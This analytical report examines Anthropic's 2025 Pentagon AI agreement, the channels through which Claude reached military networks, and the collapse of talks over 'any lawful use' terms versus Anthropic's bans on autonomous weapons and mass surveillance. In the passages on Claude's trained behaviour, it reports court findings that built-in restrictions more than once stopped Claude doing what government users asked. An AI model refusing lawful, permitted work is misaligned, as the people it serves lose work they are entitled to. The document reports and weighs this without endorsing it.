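CDAO said the awards would help the department develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". This meant Claude would work through the steps of a longer job. If the Army needed to move a unit overseas, Claude could look up which aircraft were free, draft a loading plan, list the overflight permissions still missing and send everything to a transport officer for approval. Doug Matty, then head of CDAO, spoke of using commercial AI in warfighting, intelligence, business and "enterprise information systems". An agent that matched invoices to deliveries would therefore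 have fitted the agreement, as would one that helped plan a campaign.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the agreement's purpose as "to integrate and optimize AI capabilities across DoW". Integrating a model means connecting it to systems that people already use. For example, Anthropic could have linked Claude to a personnel database so that each user got answers only from records they were allowed to see. Optimising means adjusting the connected system until it is accurate, fast or cheap enough, perhaps by rewriting the model's instructions or switching to a smaller version.

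The agreement probably did not put Claude to work throughout the department, though the court's phrase could suggest that it did. Its legal form covered prototypes and left wider use to a follow-on deal. When the two sides later began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, Anthropic described the talks as being about "an additional agreement". They would hardly have needed one if the 2025 agreement had already allowed Claude everywhere.

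Anthropic's announcement listed three things it would do with CDAO and other parts of the department:

- identify where frontier AI could have the most impact, then develop working prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data;
- work with defence experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to reduce the harm;
- exchange technical insights, performance data and feedback from operations, so that the department could adopt AI responsibly and faster.

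Only the prototypes involved building anything. The work on adversaries sounds closer to consulting. Anthropic's researchers might have shown a cyber unit how an enemy could use a language model to write convincing emails to the unit's staff, and then suggested defences. The exchange of data may have been more useful to Anthropic than it sounds. The company cannot see the military's prompts, so it learns how Claude performs in military use mostly from what the department and its contractors choose to report.

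### What Anthropic had done by March 2026

The only detailed public account of work under the agreement is in Anthropic's complaint, filed on 9 March 2026, almost eight months after the award. Anthropic said it had agreed to help the department "scope and develop use cases and, eventually, design a prototype AI service". Scoping means deciding which problems are worth tackling and what a solution would have to do. The company said it had been "scoping out potential ways" for Claude and Anthropic's professional services to help the department, and that officials had told it Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals. The complaint mentions no finished prototype and no order for one.

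That omission is fairly good evidence that none existed. Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that the military valued its work, and a prototype that soldiers or analysts were using would have helped its case. The commitment of just under $2 million also suggests this, since that is a plausible price for a planning phase. The department may have been assessing several companies' models against the same list of problems, which would explain the remark that Claude was best for "some" of them.

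The work took longer than the several weeks the Pentagon had expected for this stage. The dispute over terms may have delayed Anthropic from the autumn onwards, but it probably wasn't the only reason, because CDAO had committed no additional money to OpenAI by the following June.

### Other routes to Claude

The complaint calls the 2025 agreement Anthropic's "first direct agreement" with CDAO. This wording does not rule out earlier direct contracts with other parts of the department, though Judge Lin's account of the relationship mentions none.

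In its announcement, CDAO described the four awards separately from the department's everyday access to AI models, saying it was "also providing access" to many of the latest models by other means. Headquarters staff and the combatant commands, which run military operations, could use an Army workspace built by the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models inside the department's data platforms, including Advana, an analytics system, and Palantir's Maven Smart System. CDAO did not say in the announcement which companies' models each of these contained.

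The table compares the 2025 agreement with four other routes by which Claude reached the government, or was meant to.

| Route | Who contracted with the government | Type of network | Terms for using Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement | Anthropic, with CDAO | Not public | Not public |
| Palantir and Amazon Web Services | Palantir, as prime contractor | Classified, up to secret | Anthropic's usage policy with its government addendum |
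| GenAI.mil (planned) | Anthropic, with the department | Unclassified and classified, according to the department's plans | Never agreed |
| GSA's offer of August 2025 | Anthropic, with GSA | Probably unclassified | Not public, but presumably some form of the usage policy |
| Other contractors' products | The contractor selling the product | Depends on the product | The contractor's agreement with Anthropic, including a usage policy |

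Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with Amazon Web Services in November 2024, eight months before the CDAO award. Claude had become available earlier that month in Palantir's AI Platform, software that lets an organisation use AI models on its own data. Amazon supplied the cloud service. Palantir ran the platform in an environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to secret. The companies expected intelligence and defence staff to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns and review documents, while officials would still make the decisions. The companies first offered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

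The plan for GenAI.mil was much wider. According to GovCon Wire, the department wanted all three million of its military and civilian staff to be able to use leading models on the platform, at every level of classification. Hegseth launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department later added ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic would have dealt directly with the department, as it did under the CDAO agreement, but the department insisted on an "any lawful use" clause and the two sides never agreed on terms.

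GSA's offer appears to have excluded the Pentagon, since Judge Lin listed its customers as the "civilian executive, legislative, and judiciary". Neither she nor Anthropic, in its complaint, specified the network, but Claude's FedRAMP approval was for unclassified work. GSA could also end this arrangement without CDAO. On 27 February 2026 it announced that USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, would immediately suspend every Anthropic model, and it terminated its agreement with the company. Separately, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the Department of Energy, was preparing in July 2025 to give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude.

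Other contractors' products are the hardest route to trace. Judge Lin found that defence contractors sell products to the government that include Claude, or that they made with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". If a software company put Claude inside a maintenance app for the Air Force, Claude would run wherever the Air Force installed the app. The company's engineers might also use Claude to write code for a radar display, but the finished display would not contain Claude, and the model would never connect to a military network.

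This difference mattered once Hegseth designated the company. Amodei (2026) argued in his 5 March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation covered customers' use of Claude only "as a direct part of" their contracts with the department. On that reading, a contractor could keep using Claude for payroll but not in the maintenance app.

Civilian agencies also often got Claude from other companies. At a July 2026 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a government lawyer said that agencies frequently used AI tools through outside vendors and that several were only running pilots, according to a live account by Parloff (2026). One of Anthropic's partners had used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration and switched to a competitor's model after the ban.

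### The Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the military had used Claude in the raid. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) repeated the report but noted that NPR had not independently confirmed it. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Neither story explains what Claude did.

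The seller, the network the software ran on and the terms that applied help show which contract covered a particular use of Claude. Axios identifies the seller, but its story relies heavily on an unnamed senior official. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, provided better evidence in a memorandum he wrote on 2 March to justify the supply chain risk designation. He complained that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology, and said the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly permitted that use.

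Those words cannot describe the 2025 agreement, because Anthropic signed it directly with CDAO, with no prime contractor between them. Michael also had no obvious reason to get this wrong. He knew the contracts well, and citing the CDAO agreement would have served his argument equally well.

The passage that Judge Lin quotes from the memorandum mentions neither Maduro nor Palantir, so the link to the raid is an inference, though a strong one. Michael said in a later declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the department with "operational support software". That closely matches the official's account in Axios, in which an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid.

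The timing also rules out the main alternative, the war with Iran, in which the press has also reported Claude's use. That war began on 28 February, after Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. However, the government's lawyer spoke of an "ongoing" operation at the July hearing, whereas the executive in Axios's story was asking about a raid that was over. The lawyer may have meant the wider campaign against Venezuela, or he may have been speaking loosely.

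Anthropic and the government still disagree about what the executive asked and why. The official told Axios that the question implied disapproval, because US forces had shot people during the raid. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the department and had talked to industry partners only about "strictly technical matters". In court, the government's lawyer said the executive had questioned whether it was right to use Claude in the operation, and that the question alone had worried the prime contractor. Parloff reported that when Judge Lin asked what the question was, the lawyer replied that it was not suitable for the public record.

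The judge ruled a month later that the evidence before her did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael had not identified any step Anthropic took to stop the use. The government says the details are secret, so its account may still be right, but there is little public evidence for it.

The answer does not affect which contract applied. In the government's account, the executive went to the prime contractor, as one would expect if Anthropic had supplied Claude through that company and could not see how the military was using it. The episode also does not show a breach of Anthropic's two restrictions. Michael considered the use permitted, and Anthropic said that its talks with the department about fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were unrelated to current operations.

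### Did the $200 million contract put Claude on classified networks?

News stories often mention the contract and the classified networks together. Fortune, for example, mentioned the cancelled contract and soon afterward called Claude the only frontier model then running on classified military networks. Both statements can be true, but readers may conclude that one led to the other.

The department's use of Claude predates the CDAO award. It began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to an April 2026 D.C. Circuit order. The order appears in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. By November 2024, Palantir was offering Claude in its secret-level environment. When Anthropic announced the award, it mentioned the classified work with Palantir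 as already under way.

Google, OpenAI and xAI had matching CDAO awards, but Axios reported in February 2026 that the military was using their models only in unclassified settings, and that the Pentagon was still negotiating with them about classified work. This suggests that the award itself did not give companies access to classified networks. Anthropic's head start there came from its earlier government work. NPR reported in March that Pentagon officials had since cleared xAI and OpenAI for classified systems.

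The German broadcaster DW reported that Claude was "still heavily embedded" in the department's operational intelligence systems after the department cancelled the $200 million contract. This is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because Trump's order had given the department six months to phase Claude out, however the department had obtained it. Stronger evidence is that the department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Ending the CDAO agreement alone would have left Palantir free to keep supplying Claude.

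Anthropic might eventually have done classified work under the agreement, though no public evidence shows that it did. CDAO's announcement mentioned warfighting and intelligence, and some prototypes for those purposes would probably have needed classified data.

### The Maven targeting system

The same question applies to the Maven Smart System, where the consequences are far greater. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited a Washington Post report that Maven, "which contains Claude", helped US commanders select 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Because Claude reached Maven as part of Palantir's product, it was covered by the terms Palantir had accepted from Anthropic, including the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Whether Maven's use of Claude came close to breaking that ban depends on how much human commanders decided for themselves, which the press reports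 do not establish.

CDAO's announcement on the day of the 2025 award listed Maven as a separate way to access AI models, before Anthropic had begun any work under the agreement. People probably connect the two because CDAO both made the award and gives the department's staff access to AI models through Maven. CDAO could later have asked Anthropic to improve Claude's performance inside Maven, but that is unlikely because, by Anthropic's account, its work under the agreement had not gone beyond scoping by March 2026.

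Claude's presence in Maven does not show that Claude helped choose any particular target. Court filings in June 2026 disclosed that the military had also used a government version of xAI's Grok in Maven during the war with Iran.

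## The terms on which the talks stalled

The 2025 agreement was already in force when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over new terms. The Pentagon first raised these terms for a single platform and then wanted them in every contract through which it bought AI.

### What the two sides were negotiating

Accounts differ on what the talks were about. Reuters, reporting the standstill, described "extensive talks under a contract worth up to $200 million", which suggests a dispute over how to carry out the 2025 agreement. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), a source said the talks were about "extending a contract". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they began with a new deployment of Claude, on GenAI.mil.

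The court's description is more reliable than the news agencies' because it comes from a sworn declaration that the government did not contest, while the agencies relied on unnamed sources. When the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted to replace them with a provision letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

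The other descriptions may be imprecise. The 2025 agreement was Anthropic's direct contract with CDAO, so officials could easily have seen the GenAI.mil talks as growing out of it. "Extending" could mean widening the relationship. The department's notice gave July 2026 as the agreement's completion date, so it could also mean adding time, but Judge Lin's account of the talks mentions no plan to do that.

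The demand soon went beyond GenAI.mil. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put the clause in all its AI contracts, and on 27 February he wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". If Anthropic had accepted, the new terms would presumably have replaced the usage policy that Palantir and other partners had agreed to. Anthropic refused to change terms under which the military was already using Claude. In the passages Judge Lin quotes from its case, the government does not accuse Anthropic of breaking a contract.

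### The two restrictions and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's policy for military users banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The full text of that policy is not public, so outsiders don't know how it defines either term.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If Anthropic meant something similar in its ban on autonomous weapons, Claude could not pick out a vehicle and order a drone to strike it without a human decision in between. Claude could still sort drone footage for an officer who then chose the target. Cases between these two are harder to classify. An officer who approves a hundred of Claude's suggested targets in an hour formally makes every decision, but may not be assessing any of the targets.

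The surveillance ban covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it does not rule out following one suspect under a warrant or protect foreigners abroad. The New York Times reported that during the talks Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence. The difficult case is data about millions of Americans that the government buys rather than collects itself.

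Under a usage policy, the military may use Claude for a task only if the law and the policy both allow it. The "any lawful use" clause removes the second condition. The two arrangements differ only for legal uses that the policy forbids, so the practical importance of the dispute depends on how many such uses there are. If the law already prohibited everything Anthropic wanted to prohibit, neither side would lose anything by accepting the other's terms.

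A clause allowing any lawful use also permits more as soon as Congress or the department relaxes a rule, while a named prohibition stays as it was. The clause weakens the supplier's position in a dispute over a particular use as well. With a surveillance ban in the contract, Anthropic could object that a program broke the ban even if government lawyers had approved it. Under the clause, it would have to show that the program was illegal, usually without access to the facts.

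### From the autumn to the standstill

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It is hard to say how large a concession this was, because Judge Lin does not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up, and the military's version of the policy was already looser than the commercial one.

The most damaging exchange seems to have happened early. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear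 attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear attack.

Given the dates and the subject, these are probably all the same conversation. In the memorandum that justified the supply chain risk designation, Michael turned it into a claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy, and noted that the company had been offering to allow exceptions. Her reading seems right, but the offer was understandably badly received, because a commander with minutes to respond to a missile cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The two sides could have written an exception for missile defence into the contract in advance, and Amodei seems to have tried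 something like it. Michael rejected the line Amodei drew, writing that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy. In its section on "responsible AI", he rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered that "any lawful use" language go into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Michael, who could in principle have offered Anthropic special terms before then, was now bound by a written order from his superior. An exception for one company would also have given the others reason to ask for the same.

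Michael wrote to Amodei that month after weeks of silence, "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei held to the two restrictions. On 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. He said they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". In another message he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

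In the emails, Amodei kept explaining what Claude could not safely do, while Michael wanted Anthropic to agree that the decision belonged to the department. More technical detail would not have helped secure that agreement. Even so, Judge Lin found the private talks "consistently respectful", and Amodei offered more than once to help move the department to another supplier.

By the end of January, the disagreement was public. In an essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI and wrote that AI should support national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

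Reuters then reported that the talks were at a standstill, citing six people familiar with them. Anthropic's representatives had raised concerns that officials could use Claude to spy on Americans or to help target weapons without enough human oversight. Pentagon officials, citing the 9 January memorandum, replied that they should be able to use commercial AI regardless of a company's usage policy, as long as they obeyed US law. Some of the sources added that the Pentagon would probably still need Anthropic's help, because Claude is trained to avoid steps that might cause harm and Anthropic's staff would have to adapt it.

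The court record later confirmed most of this story. The two sides' positions were indeed at a "standstill", but the two men kept exchanging emails and drafts for another five weeks. Anthropic told Reuters that it was in "productive discussions". The Pentagon also had a reason to keep talking. An official told Axios in mid-February that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work.

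### The last days of the talks

Amodei publicly answered Hegseth's ultimatum on 26 February, a day before it expired. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". But he said that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He concluded that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the clause. According to The Next Web, he privately told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

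Many later accounts say the talks broke down over the analysis of data acquired in bulk. The New York Times gave a detailed account, citing people briefed on the negotiations. On a call with Anthropic executives, Michael said the Pentagon wanted the company to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, but did not get to. Shortly afterwards Hegseth declared the talks over.

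The sources are anonymous, so we cannot tell which side they favoured, and the passages Judge Lin quotes from the drafts do not show whether their account is accurate. The account does fit the emails, in which Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance. It also fits the contract language on the same kind of data that the Pentagon agreed to with OpenAI three days later.

Bulk data was probably the last point the two sides discussed on 27 February, but it was not the only one still open. Autonomous weapons were another major sticking point, according to The Atlantic's reconstruction, as summarised by The Decoder. Anthropic did not reject them in principle and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. But it turned down a proposed compromise to keep Claude in the cloud, meaning in remote data centres, and out of the weapons themselves. That arrangement would not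 have ensured that a person made the decisions, because a model in a data centre can still choose a target and send the instruction to a drone over a network.

The talks then resumed. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designations, Michael wrote to Amodei that he had reviewed the latest draft with the department's lawyers and thought the two sides were "very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, and said he was running out of time. Two days earlier, his memorandum had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Judge Lin found the message and the memorandum difficult to reconcile.

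The email is good evidence that the gap was small by then, or at least that the Pentagon's negotiator thought so, but it does not show which side had made concessions. Later that day, Anthropic received the notices of its designation. The Information also published a memorandum in which Amodei told his staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their deal was "just straight up lies". Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach an agreement.

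### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth's main premise was that elected leaders decide how the military fights. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should determine the destiny of the armed forces. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view in September, writing that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

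Anthropic accepted this premise. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The premise means that the government may decide what operations to run and which tools to buy for them, but the clause does not follow from it. A shipping company that refuses to carry ammunition has not taken command of the army, which can hire another shipper. The Pentagon's conclusion follows only if a supplier must also sell on whatever terms the government chooses, and American law does not generally require that. Judge Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

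The Pentagon also argued that the law already limits what the military may do. Michael complained of terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". On this view, Congress, the courts and the department's own rules had set the necessary limits, and a company should not add to them.

The existing limits on autonomous weapons are weaker than this suggests. Directive 3000.09 requires extensive testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is departmental policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The laws of war also apply, but they govern what an attack may do and to whom, and they don't plainly require a person to approve each strike.

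Surveillance law is stricter, but it has a gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company, but it did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. If buying data does not count as surveillance, a government lawyer can sincerely say that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and still approve the purchase of location data on millions of them. The Pentagon's assurances therefore offer less protection than they seem to, which is why Anthropic wanted a promise specifically about commercial data.

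The Pentagon's most serious premise was that a supplier's limits amount to a veto. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto", and Hegseth told Amodei in person that no supplier would hold one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worried about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical tool "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

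Anthropic had no literal veto, because the limits were purely contractual and it had no technical means of enforcing them, as Judge Lin found. By the time of the summary judgment ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation.

A weaker version of the objection is still valid. A promise can affect behaviour even when nobody can enforce it by pressing a button, since military lawyers have to advise commanders on what the contract allows, and a prime contractor may hesitate if it fears a breach. By the government's account, a contractor became worried when an Anthropic executive asked about the operation discussed in the last section. The D.C. Circuit also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. But any contractual limit has this effect, and clearer definitions and a quick procedure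 for resolving doubts would have reduced it without removing the limits.

Claude's trained behaviour is harder for Anthropic to explain away. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit's majority noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Fortune (2026) likewise described the two restrictions as being in both the contract and the model. These accounts are in tension with the California finding, but can largely be reconciled with it. Judge Lin was describing the usage policy on models the military had installed, and the refusals she discusses involved the commercial model at a civilian health agency. Neither court's findings, as reported, include a case in which Claude Gov refused a lawful military order. The Pentagon could still fairly ask for a commitment that Claude Gov would not refuse one, but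 such a commitment is quite different from permission for any lawful use.

At the oral argument in Washington in May, the government relied more on the restrictions Anthropic might add later. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That concern is reasonable when a supplier can rewrite its policy at any time, but the parties could have addressed it in the contract by fixing the list of restrictions for the life of the agreement. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic would have refused.

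### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's first argument on weapons was about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and cannot match the critical judgment of trained troops, Fortune reported. This is plausible, because a language model can be right thousands of times and then fail on an input that looks ordinary to a person. If a weapon acts without human approval, nobody can catch such a mistake before it kills someone.

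The Pentagon had a decent reply, which was that it could decide for itself whether Claude was good enough. It knows far more than Anthropic about combat, it tests each Claude model before using it, and its own directive requires testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. If Anthropic was right that Claude wasn't good enough, the tests should show it, and the ban would be unnecessary.

How persuasive this argument is depends on how much one trusts the tests. Anthropic knows things about its models' failures that a customer might miss, and officials under pressure to field a weapon may accept a result that the developer would not. But Anthropic has published no threshold at which it would call Claude ready. A restriction based on current reliability should end when reliability improves, so a customer could reasonably ask what evidence would end it. Anthropic's offer to help improve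 such systems suggests that it saw the ban as temporary, but offering research does not set a date or standard for lifting it.

Anthropic's larger fear about surveillance was that Claude would do it well. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, saying that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

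Suppose an agency buys a year of location records from a broker. The records contain no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another usually identifies its owner. By adding browsing histories and a list of whose phones are often near each other, the agency can tell who attends a particular mosque, who visited a clinic and who went to a protest. A model could do this for everyone in the data, where a team of analysts could cover only a few hundred people. No single record reveals much, and buying each one may be legal, but together they give the government a file on the whole population. The older legal limits worked partly because nobody had the staff to read everything.

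If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should fix it. Congress can change the rules for every supplier at once, whereas a private contract binds only one company's customers and stops applying when they switch. This is a real weakness in the restriction as public policy, but it did not oblige Anthropic to supply the tool in the meantime. Anthropic's ban also did not prevent Congress from authorising such surveillance or the Pentagon from using another model for it.

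Anthropic also held that a supplier may decline terms. Judge Lin agreed, writing that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals court that if the government did not trust the model, it could simply stop doing business with the company.

The Pentagon's best response was that by 2026 it could not simply stop using Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports Michael's account of defence leaders realising that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access. A supplier's refusal matters more when the buyer has no alternative. This explains the Pentagon's alarm and is a good reason to have several suppliers. It is a weaker reason to force new terms on Anthropic, because the department had become dependent on Claude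 while the two restrictions were in force, and Anthropic had offered to help with an orderly exit.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. The next day it published the key passages in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which shows what "any lawful use" looked like in a signed contract.

OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon the clause it had wanted, which lets it use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also announced red lines, including on both subjects in Anthropic's dispute, and claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

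The contractual limits in the published February wording did not support that claim. They barred the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". They also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. An agency that lawfully bought location data and analysed it under some internal procedure could say that its monitoring was constrained. Both passages mostly restated what the "all lawful purposes" clause already implied. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", which was a fair criticism of this part of the February text.

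OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) took up that question within days. The published wording makes OpenAI's reading doubtful. Only Directive 3000.09 is given a date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general. If the department dropped a requirement for human control next year, the natural reading is that the restriction would shrink too. A clause elsewhere might prevent this, but OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

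On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences. They bar intentional use of the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", which includes deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

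This was a substantial change because it names commercial data, the subject on which Anthropic's talks had reportedly ended three days earlier, and appears to forbid some things that the law may allow. The Pentagon was therefore willing after all, at least with OpenAI, to accept exceptions to "any lawful use."

The new wording may still allow some surveillance of Americans. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If analysts bought the location records of every phone near the Mexican border to find foreign smugglers, they would collect data on many thousands of Americans without targeting any of them, and it is unclear whether the wording prohibits that. Anthropic had wanted a promise not to use Claude on such data at all, which would have been easier to apply. But the exclusion of the NSA went further than Anthropic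 had asked, since the company was willing to serve the agency.

OpenAI relied more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI controls. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using a model, and OpenAI can update them. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part in the work. OpenAI said these measures would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

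OpenAI kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude, so its arrangement carried a greater risk of a company interfering with a military operation. That fits poorly with the Pentagon's argument about vetoes. Most likely, the Pentagon cared less about practical control than about the principle that the law sets the boundary. OpenAI accepted that principle in writing and then negotiated exceptions, while Anthropic refused to start from there. The Pentagon may also have trusted OpenAI more, or had less to fear from a system it did not yet depend on.

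OpenAI's technical limits on weapons are weaker than it suggested. It argued that a cloud system could not power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running the model on the weapon. Anthropic had rejected the same reasoning. The classifiers are known only from OpenAI's own description of a classified system, so outsiders cannot check how well they work.

### Google and xAI

Much less is known about the other two companies because the text of their contracts does not appear to be public. According to Ma, Michael said in early March that he wanted the same terms for every laboratory, that xAI had already joined, and that he was still pursuing Google for the classified work. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies.

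Google and xAI probably accepted some form of "any lawful use". Hegseth's order applied to every AI contract, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon had refused to host Claude without the clause. Hegseth also told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI accepted the clause and still obtained limits through an amendment, so the clause alone does not show what Google or xAI agreed to. It would be especially useful to know whether either company received the language on commercial data.

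Financial disclosures show that Michael held stock in xAI, as The Next Web noted, citing reporting by The Guardian and ProPublica. This gave him a possible personal interest in a competitor of Anthropic, but nothing in the published emails suggests that it shaped the terms he offered, and the clause he asked for was one his superior had ordered for everyone.

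## How the agreement could be ended, and how it was

The Pentagon could have ended the agreement quietly. It is known to have committed only about $2 million under the 2025 agreement, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth instead used powers that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems. The lawsuits over those powers have produced hundreds of pages, but the public record contains very little about the cancellation of the agreement itself.

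### The warnings

Reuters reported the standstill in January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Hegseth's remark about AI models that would not let the military fight wars also referred to the talks with Anthropic. It is unclear which outlet first reported that the Pentagon might cancel the agreement.

In mid-February, a senior administration official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including scaling back or ending the partnership with Anthropic. The official complained that it was unclear what the two restrictions covered, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. But the military would need "an orderly replacement" before ending the partnership. This threat came from one unnamed person on one side of a negotiation, so it is better evidence of the message the administration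 wanted to send than of any decision.

Hegseth delivered the ultimatum when he met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

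Neither threat was an ordinary cancellation, and the two were hard to reconcile. If Anthropic endangered military systems, the government should not force it to keep supplying them. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressuring Anthropic to sign.

### The ways out

The government had at least five options, which differ in what it must show and in how far the consequences reach.

| Option | What happens | What the government must show | Did it apply to the 2025 agreement? |
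|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The term runs out and nobody renews it | Nothing | Yes, in July 2027, or July 2026 if the department's notice was right |
| Termination for convenience | The government ends a contract early for its own reasons | That this is "in the Government's interest" | Only if the parties wrote in such a right |
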